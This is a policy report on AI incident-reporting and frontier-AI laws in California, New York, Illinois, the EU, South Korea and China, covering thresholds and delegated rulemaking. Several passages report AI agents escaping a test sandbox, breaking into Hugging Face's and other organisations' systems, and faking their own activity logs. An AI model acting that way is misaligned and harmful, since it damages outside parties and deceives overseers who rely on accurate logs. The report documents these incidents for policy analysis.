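No public record shows how many reports California has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page through which companies and the public file reports, gives no figures. As CalMatters (2025) pointed out before the law took effect, nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, so neither state can have received reports under them. In Europe, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the number of incident reports.

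The first official figures from California should come in 2027, when Cal OES begins sending the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed. The report will leave out the internal-use summaries. On the standard three-month schedule, a large developer would have sent its first summary by about the end of March 2026 and its third by the end of September. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries, and the law limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators are therefore least likely to see the summaries, although these are the most regular information California collects.

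Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. She also said that no frontier company's models had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If that was still true in 2026, a count of zero incident reports would not show whether companies were complying.

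The first prominent test of California's AI law produced no mandatory report. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the law's exemption for safety evaluations. But the exemption covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception. The law also requires that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Cal OES could have decided that it did not. Reasonable officials might disagree about that,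 and a company has to make the same judgement itself before Cal OES hears about an incident.

The Code of Practice might have led to a report, because it lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that a company must report within five days. But a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a research model it has never put on the European market.

California's legislators learned more by inviting companies to speak at an August hearing, which was scheduled before news of the OpenAI attack broke. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic says that after the attack the company reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. SB 53 did not require this review.

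In September 2024 the federal Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations report to it every quarter. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. The bureau had run a pilot survey of developers in 2024, but the answers were confidential.

### The stricter bill came first

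California's legislature passed a strict AI bill before it required disclosure. The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required leading developers to have annual independent audits and to maintain a way of shutting their models down. According to LegiPlex, which summarises legislation, developers would also have had to report safety incidents and submit statements of compliance to the attorney general. California required reports in 2025, New York shortened the deadline, and Illinois added audits. Without SB 1047, the state laws seem to fit what a supporter of early monitoring might expect, which is that governments begin with disclosure, learn from what companies disclose, and then regulate more strictly.

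Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the risks hypothetical, and OpenAI had opposed it.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the group's advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Late amendments narrowed the range of incidents that developers had to report and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Newsom signed the bill that September.

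Much of the apparent growth in these duties since then is a return to the 2024 bill, SB 1047. That bill also had a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and its audits would have started in January 2026, two years before those in Illinois. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years, which matches that gap. Wiener, who wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he made the claim, believes it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Because the bill was vetoed, no one can know how well companies would have obeyed it.

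### Lawmakers copied the text

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect SB 53 to give policymakers evidence for later policy. They call the problem it addresses an "evidence dilemma", a version of Collingridge's dilemma, and note that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Some of them helped to develop the approach. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic.

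The dates make it hard to attribute later laws to evidence gathered under earlier ones. New York's legislature passed its own version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a compromise that replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. Legislators introduced the agreed amendments in the first week of January 2026, days after SB 53 took effect, so New York had settled its terms when California could have received hardly any reports. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

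New York copied its rules for incident reports from SB 53. Its list of what a report must contain, as reproduced by the insurance publisher IRMI, has the same four items in the same order, including the phrase "short and plain statement". New York's legislators had no experience with such reports from which to judge whether those four items were enough.

Illinois had a little more time, as its legislature passed SB 315 on 27 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. By then, developers on the standard schedule would have sent Cal OES one round of confidential summaries on internal use. Legislators may have read the companies' published frameworks, but there is much stronger evidence that they borrowed from other states' laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as modelled substantially on the Californian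 and New York acts, with many of the same core obligations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* traces its categories of developer to California. The idea of audits was already in SB 1047, so it did not come from California's reports. The audits were also not a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which became public ten days after Pritzker signed the law.

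Copying an existing law saves drafting time and gives legislators a text that companies have already accepted, and similar rules in several states make compliance cheaper. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together have created a national standard in practice. OpenAI, which didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, later backed the New York and Illinois laws and calls the strategy "reverse federalism". These benefits come from passing a law early, and a state could gain them from a law that collected no information.

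SB 53 is the best example of disclosure leading to regulation. Before 2025 the main developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily. California's legislators found that these were not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public, and gave this as a reason for making publication compulsory. The information came from the companies' own websites, without any earlier duty to report to the state.

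### After the attack on Hugging Face

The summer's incidents changed what California's politicians were willing to consider. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a duty to disclose attacks by AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. The change would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but its narrow definition would leave out other dangerous behaviour, such as a model sabotaging its own developer's research.

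In September Newsom signed two laws on outside verification. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The incidents don't fully explain these laws, because legislators had already introduced both bills in February 2025. The laws help provide auditors, but making audits mandatory would take another law.

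Newsom proposed such a duty on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) sets out the recommendations of a group he had convened by executive order in September. The state would write baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. One of the group's advisers was Gillian Hadfield, who with Jack Clark had earlier proposed licensed private regulators.

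These proposals go well beyond SB 1047 in some respects, and the announcement links them to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. Developers and victims, not California's reporting system, disclosed the best-known of those incidents, so the recommendations are better evidence that governments respond to public failures than that they learn from confidential reports. They were still only recommendations in December 2026.

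SB 53 did help in a less direct way. Because it set a threshold, legislators could ask an official in public whether the attack had met it, and his answer exposed the gap. OpenAI could then propose a specific amendment, and Newsom's group could recommend wider reporting. The Carnegie paper, written a week before the recommendations, also concluded that California needed to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents. Without SB 53, Wiener would have needed a new bill, and companies could have disputed whether the state should collect reports at all.

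### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislators have also borrowed from the states. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications. This definition closely follows SB 53. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports, risk-management frameworks and model cards (short public descriptions of a model), with heavier duties for larger developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day and no further progress by early September.

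Most of the bill was written before OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, although it was introduced just afterward. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released seven weeks before the bill. The post describes Congress's speed as surprising, but the sponsors could move quickly because they had already written the text. Given the timing, the news may have encouraged them to introduce it.

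Representative Nathaniel Moran had proposed a narrower bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The Great American AI Act contained a similar duty, but Moran believed a separate bill would attract support from both parties and pass more quickly, the business news site PYMNTS reported. His bill would return the job of collecting reports to the Commerce Department, whose own reporting rule had lapsed the year before.

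A federal law could also stop states from adding duties. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill would set a "uniform national standard" for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk, to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Developers nationwide would then face audits, which only Illinois now requires. But California might be unable to adopt some of Newsom's November proposals, and the federal law could override some or all of SB 53.

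## How can reporting rules be tightened without a new law?

A government can tighten reporting rules without a new law if the legislature has already given an executive body delegated power, which is authority to make or change rules within limits set by law. China's internet regulator writes its own filing rules for algorithms and models, so it rarely needs a new law to tighten them. Elsewhere, a government's options depend on what power each law delegates. Most of the changes that Newsom's group recommended would need a new statute.

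If developers learn to train dangerous models with a third of the computing power they once needed, officials may want to lower the compute threshold so that the law still covers those models.

| | Threshold in December 2026 | Who can move it | Time needed | Has anyone moved it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 operations | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts the change, plus drafting | Apparently not |
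| California | 10^26 | The legislature and governor; the Department of Technology only advises | About a year after a recommendation | No; first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | 10^26 | The legislature and governor | As long as a bill takes | No |
| South Korea | 10^26 | The president, by decree | About two months after the draft appears, plus drafting | No sign of a change since the decree first set it |

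### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's online guide, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold for systemic risk as technology evolves.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change, and notifies Parliament and the Council, the body of national ministers. Either of them can block the change within three months, or extend that period by another three. Blocking it takes an absolute majority of Parliament's members (361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council. They can reject the change but not rewrite it. If both say early that they won't object, it can take effect sooner. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time.

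The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power, since the copy of the law on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act still has the original figure. It could also use the power to loosen the rules. Computing gets cheaper every year, so more models pass the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission may want to raise it before it wants to lower it.

Article 51 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act also lets the European Commission designate a single model as a systemic risk without changing the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The criteria, listed in *Annex XIII*, include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Parliament and the Council cannot veto the designation, though the company can contest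 it.

This flexibility makes the law less predictable. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law instead of resolving it, because "systemic risk" is a flexible and uncertain legal category. A developer just below 10^25 can't be sure it is exempt from the heavier duties.

Guidelines are quicker still. The Commission issued some in July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began, partly to answer companies that had complained about the burden, as Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported. They addressed when a company that modifies an existing model becomes responsible for a new one, a question that Winter and Bullock blame on the Act's drafting. The Commission decided that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the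 compute that went into the original. Courts don't have to accept that reading, but companies have good reason to follow it because the Commission imposes the fines.

The two- to 15-day deadlines for incident reports come from the Code of Practice, which the AI Office and the companies can revise without Parliament or the Council. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), which introduces a Korean guide to the Code, warns that providers who don't use the Code may face a heavier burden of proof. That gives companies a reason to accept a stricter version, but they could still refuse.

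### California

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 let the attorney general rewrite the law's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but legislators dropped that provision. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology, the state's IT agency, to review three definitions every year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department sends its recommendations to the legislature and can't change the definitions itself, though an article in Lawfare incorrectly describes it as able to do so.

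The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. If the department recommended a lower threshold that day, a legislator would have to introduce a bill in the following weeks, both chambers would have to pass it by September, and the governor would have to sign it by October. An ordinary statute would then take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgent one could take effect immediately, but it would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

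In the meantime the threshold would become less accurate. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, cites a historical pattern of algorithms doubling in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need about 3 × 10^25 in January 2028. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, threefold a year, it would need about 8 × 10^24. The leading developers would probably still be above the threshold because they keep spending more on each model, but the law would miss less advanced companies whose models matched the best of 2025. Legislators anticipated this in the law's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where they wrote that such models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may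 be needed at that time".

The department also has to decide how to count compute when a company modifies an existing model, which is harder than choosing a threshold. SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to that used for the original training. Lawfare points out that Airbnb, which uses the Chinese company Alibaba's open Qwen models, might technically become a frontier developer by adapting one for customer service. But if the law ignored the original training, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, could build near-frontier products on open models without being covered.

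The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including federal and international thresholds, the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, and whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. The list does not include the confidential reports that developers send to Cal OES. The department gathered comments through a public form until the end of May 2026 and asked contributors to leave out confidential information. The law allows the two agencies to talk but doesn't require them to combine what they know, which is a weakness if California's monitoring is meant to improve its rules.

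### New York

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has more power over what companies report than over which companies have to report. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the thresholds at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and gives no agency express power to change them. But it authorises the office to make rules that carry out the Act and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements", such as further information after an incident or copies of companies' safety frameworks. State agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments for 60 days, so the office could add such a requirement within months.

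Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. A company could still argue that a power to "consider" requirements isn't a power to impose them. New York's highest court overruled an agency on similar grounds in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), striking down smoking rules that a state health council wrote after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on a law. The judges held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature.

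The office will have an advantage over California's Department of Technology because it will receive the incident reports and summaries of internal use, write the rules, and recommend changes to the Act in its annual reports from 2028. Officials who notice that the reports leave out something important will be able to ask for it. They cannot do so yet because the Act is not in force.

Legislators can also move quickly if they agree. The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 defined covered developers by how much they spent on compute, and replacing that test with the revenue threshold took a second statute, as The National Law Review explains. She signed it about three months later. It passed that quickly because she and the legislature had settled the terms beforehand, and a future governor who wanted a lower threshold couldn't count on such an agreement.

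### South Korea

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* notes that the Act leaves this threshold to presidential decree. A decree goes through the cabinet but doesn't need a vote in the National Assembly.

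The Ministry of Science and ICT published a draft decree on 12 November 2025 and took comments for 40 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, partly to match the American figure, and was due to take effect with the Act, ten weeks after the draft appeared. A later amendment on other subjects had a similar timetable. The ministry published it on 21 May 2026 and planned to bring it into force on 21 July, according to a notice from the law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

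The government has also used the decree to limit the duty to systems that pass the threshold, use the most advanced technology, and risk broadly and seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Lowering the threshold would therefore add only models that also met the other two conditions. When the draft appeared, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would hurt competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025).

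The ministry can set finer details in a notice, which ranks below a decree. In August 2026 it was consulting on one that would require companies to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. Within seven days of that report, they would have to describe their first response, and within 15 days they would have to send a full account of the cause, the damage and a plan to prevent a repeat. *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a submission from BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, describes these reports as an additional duty. The Act itself requires a system for monitoring and responding to incidents.

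BSA asked the ministry to wait because an expert group, which has been reviewing the Act since March 2026, may decide that compute is the wrong test. Companies would then have prepared for rules that soon changed. BSA also predicted that vague definitions would lead to many trivial reports, or tempt companies to assess fewer risks so that they had less to report. Its members have an interest in delay, but Mulani and Whittlestone, who wanted more reporting, also worried that companies required to hand over bad test results would be tempted to assess fewer risks.

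Some of the objections can't be resolved by decree. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues that compute doesn't reliably predict risk and that Korea should stop using it as the test. The government can change the compute threshold by decree, but the Act itself makes compute the test, so ITIF had to ask for an amendment.

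### SB 1047 and the price of DeepSeek

Winter and Bullock think legislators should usually let an agency define a frontier model. Their main example is SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, about five months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best available. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and that replacing it would have taken another bill and many more months, if one could pass at all.

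The $6 million figure covers only the final training run, so building DeepSeek's model from nothing would have cost more. DeepSeek multiplied the roughly 2.8 million hours its chips spent on that run by a rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it doesn't show what the company paid for its chips or staff.

This objection matters less for SB 1047, though, because the bill also excluded salaries and failed experiments, and priced training compute at average cloud rates. DeepSeek's figure is therefore close to the cost that would have counted under the bill, and the base model would have fallen far below $100 million.

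The DeepSeek example is a weaker argument for letting agencies adjust thresholds. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and outside estimates put DeepSeek's base model at only a few times 10^24 operations. The final bill let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027 but fixed the dollar figure except for inflation, so lowering the compute threshold could not have brought a $6 million model under the bill.

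An agency with full control would also have had to decide whether to cover a low-cost model like DeepSeek's at all. A threshold of a few million dollars would have reached many start-ups, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost test to reassure such companies. The most expensive American models would still have cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek disproved the assumption that only a very expensive training run could produce a leading model. It did so in about five months, which is less time than California normally needs to amend a statute but more than South Korea needs to amend a decree.

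### Who would hold the definition in Washington

Members of Congress have proposed both arrangements. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. It defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, so the department's experts would save Congress some drafting. But the new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which needs a vote in both chambers and the president's signature, as an ordinary bill does.

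Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would instead leave the definition to an agency. This would be more flexible, but federal rulemaking is slow too. After President Biden's executive order called for reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security took more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule, which was later abandoned.

Biden's officials based that rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure industrial supplies for national defence. Winter and Bullock note that when the bureau asked for comments, the AI companies did not object to reporting in principle, though some conservatives disputed the legal basis. Because Biden had started the process without Congress, Trump could end it the same way. A duty written into a statute would have lasted longer, even if an agency controlled the details.

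### Limits on delegation

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators delegate changes only to the "non-essential elements" of a law, and requires them to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The AI Act's list of what the Commission may amend, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*, includes the threshold for systemic risk and the list of high-risk AI systems. Raising or lowering the 10^25 threshold is clearly within that power. Winter and Bullock object that the Act regulates models, while some other laws regulate the companies that make them. The Commission can't change that by delegated act.

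In the United States, the Supreme Court has made it harder for federal agencies to interpret old laws broadly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Court also recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, in which case judges mainly check that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A bill that expressly lets the Commerce Department define "frontier model" is therefore much safer than one that leaves the term vague and relies on the department to interpret it.

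The court also requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can make a decision of vast economic and political importance, a rule it called the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Requiring a few more companies to send in reports probably wouldn't count as such a decision, but an agency that used a reporting law to halt training runs would almost certainly lose in court. Neither ruling controls how state courts review state agencies, so *Boreali* is a bigger legal risk for New York's office.

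### From a report to a licence

An agency can't turn a reporting duty into a licensing requirement by lowering a threshold or adding questions to a form. A company with a duty to report can carry on once it has sent its report, but a company that needs a licence has to wait for permission, which an official can refuse.

New York's law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must name the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the state office that receives it may ask for more. But the law doesn't provide for the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. A year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the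 smallest company covered.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Legislators put that power in the AI Act itself, but a company still doesn't need permission before releasing a model. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would go further by forbidding developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in the testing programme.

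Legislators in California and New York would have to vote on the emergency shutdowns that Newsom's group recommended. California's Department of Technology could not introduce them through its yearly review, and New York's office could not add them as a reporting requirement.

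## How did China build a series of AI rules on one filing system?

Chinese officials turned a filing duty into something close to a licence without a legislative vote. In March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, opened a registry in which companies had to describe the algorithms that choose what people see online. The rules let companies file after launch, but by late 2023 the CAC was holding back chatbots until it was satisfied with how they behaved.

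The CAC and its partner ministries have since attached several more AI rules to the same registry. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Sheehan (2023) compares the registry to scaffolding that makes each later rule easier to build. He also thinks officials gain technical knowledge and industry contacts in the process. Supporters of early monitoring make the same argument about governments in general, and China's registry has been running since before ChatGPT's release.

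### The quarrel over Toutiao

By 2016 Toutiao, from the company that later created TikTok, was China's most popular news app. Its algorithm chose stories to match readers' interests. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief, and the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, soon responded that algorithms made editors more necessary. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the first rule back to this dispute. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, but at Toutiao software decided which stories to promote. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks.

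The idea of a registry has two possible sources. In 2016 the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry, nobody could know whether Baidu had altered its results for money. Later, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Chinese officials also had much experience with filing systems, which they keep for construction projects, books and the colour of each car. The CAC had set one up for blockchains in 2019.

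The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and three other agencies signed the final version with it that December. By then the rules also addressed other concerns, including the treatment of food-delivery drivers, after a 2020 magazine article described how the apps' schedules pushed drivers to run red lights.

### Five rules in five years

The next rules covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. The tech company Tencent had promoted the phrase as less alarming than "deepfake", and regulators adopted it, defining it broadly enough to include chatbots. They signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC decided that rules written with deepfakes in mind were not enough for chatbots, and it published a new draft by April.

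Article 17 of China's generative AI measures requires companies to follow the filing procedure in the rules on recommendation algorithms. Two later sets of rules, on labelling AI-generated content and on AI companions, also use the same registry.

| Rules | Draft | Issued | In force | From draft to force | Use of the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months | Created it |
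| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | 11½ months | Added a separate filing for technical supporters |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | Require an algorithm filing |
| Labelling | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | 11½ months | Companies submit labelling details when they file |
| Human-like interaction | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | 6½ months | Require an algorithm filing, which officials check every year |

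### How Baidu filed ERNIE

A company must file an algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The CAC had used the same wording in a 2018 document on security assessments for internet services. The test is whether a service could influence what people think or do together, regardless of the model's technical ability. In practice, the requirement is broad. The first filings included search filters and apps that recommended parenting tips, and some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app because it used several algorithms.

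According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Baidu has two filings for its chatbot, ERNIE, under the deep synthesis rules. It filed once as a "service provider", for the app and website that the public uses, and once as "technical support", for the products it sells to other companies. A business that buys the technology and offers it to the public also has to make its own filing.

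Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a Chinese law firm's guide, describes the procedure. The company begins by identifying itself and naming the department responsible for algorithm security. It also sets out its policies on monitoring, emergencies and ethical review. Once an official has approved this, the company describes the algorithm and uploads a security self-assessment, which covers:

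- how the algorithm works, with its data and model;
- the risks the company has found;
- what it does to control them.

A chatbot provider must also explain how it polices content, labels generated material and counters rumours. Finally, the company lists its products or, if filing as technical support, describes the support it gives.

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes a page in the CAC's user manual where companies must list the name and source of every training dataset, whether public or built in-house. They must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The CAC has 30 working days to complete a filing, but Zhong Lun's lawyers warn that corrections can stretch the process beyond two months.

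The public sees only a small part of what companies file. When the CAC released the first 30 filings in August 2022, each was usually a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, contained little that a user couldn't have guessed. It described an algorithm that adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". The CAC keeps the rest private to protect trade secrets, and companies don't appear to hand over the underlying code.

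### A second filing for chatbots

Article 17 reads as though chatbots would go through the algorithm filing, but in practice the CAC added another procedure, which Chinese lawyers usually call the large-model filing. In interviews for *Bit Wise* between April and June 2024, several of those lawyers described the algorithm filing as largely a formality and the new one as much harder.

For the second filing, a company submits another security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that the CAC's provincial office can test the model before launch. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains the model and officials test it again, sometimes several times. The provincial office sends the file to the central CAC, which publishes a list of successful services separate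 from the algorithm registry. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial officials did the testing themselves or only forwarded documents, and some said the CAC had hired outside testers.

According to Sheehan, an October 2023 draft standard for the tests required that less than 4% of the material in any training dataset be objectionable and that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive questions be acceptable. The sensitive subjects included ideology, politics, race and gender.

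Scholars disagree about whether the filing works as a registration or a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan thinks officials turned a registration into something more like a licence by refusing to accept filings until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for chatbots open to the public, because officials test those before launch and can keep them offline. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens, because the CAC lists only successes and a company doesn't formally fail, since it can adjust its model and apply again. In May 2024 the news site 36kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the filing, but 60 of them came from academic institutions that may never have meant to release them.

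The lawyers described a procedure that kept changing. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of them said. A regulator that works this way moves quickly, but companies have trouble finding out what the rules are.

### Filings up to December 2026

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to a CAC notice of 20 November 2026. MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) that the total was 190 in August 2024 and 748 at the end of 2025, with 446 added during 2025. The CAC added another 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

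Apps that simply call a model someone else has filed go through a lighter procedure, which the CAC calls registration, at its local offices. By the same date, 955 had registered. Both kinds of service must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. The totals don't count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out, so they are a poor guide to how many Chinese firms can build an advanced model.

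The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible mark on AI-generated content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's data. The deep synthesis rules already required watermarks and conspicuous labels, but in less detail.

The rules on human-like interaction services apply to AI companions and other services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Ordinary customer service, question-answering and work assistants are exempt if they don't do this. Since 15 July 2026, providers have had to remind users to take a break after every two hours of continuous use, and they may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Article 26 of the rules (full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa, 2026) requires providers to make an algorithm filing under the 2022 recommendation rules and officials to check the filed material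 every year.

Most of the useful information comes from a separate security assessment, which the provider sends to the provincial CAC office. The provider must do an assessment when it launches a service, adds relevant functions, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how many people use the service, for how long, how old they are, and how the company deals with users in crisis. Provincial officials review these reports every year and can inspect the company in person. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing, and can refuse to list it if it hasn't. By the end of October, the CAC's list of filed generative AI services included its first human-like interaction service.

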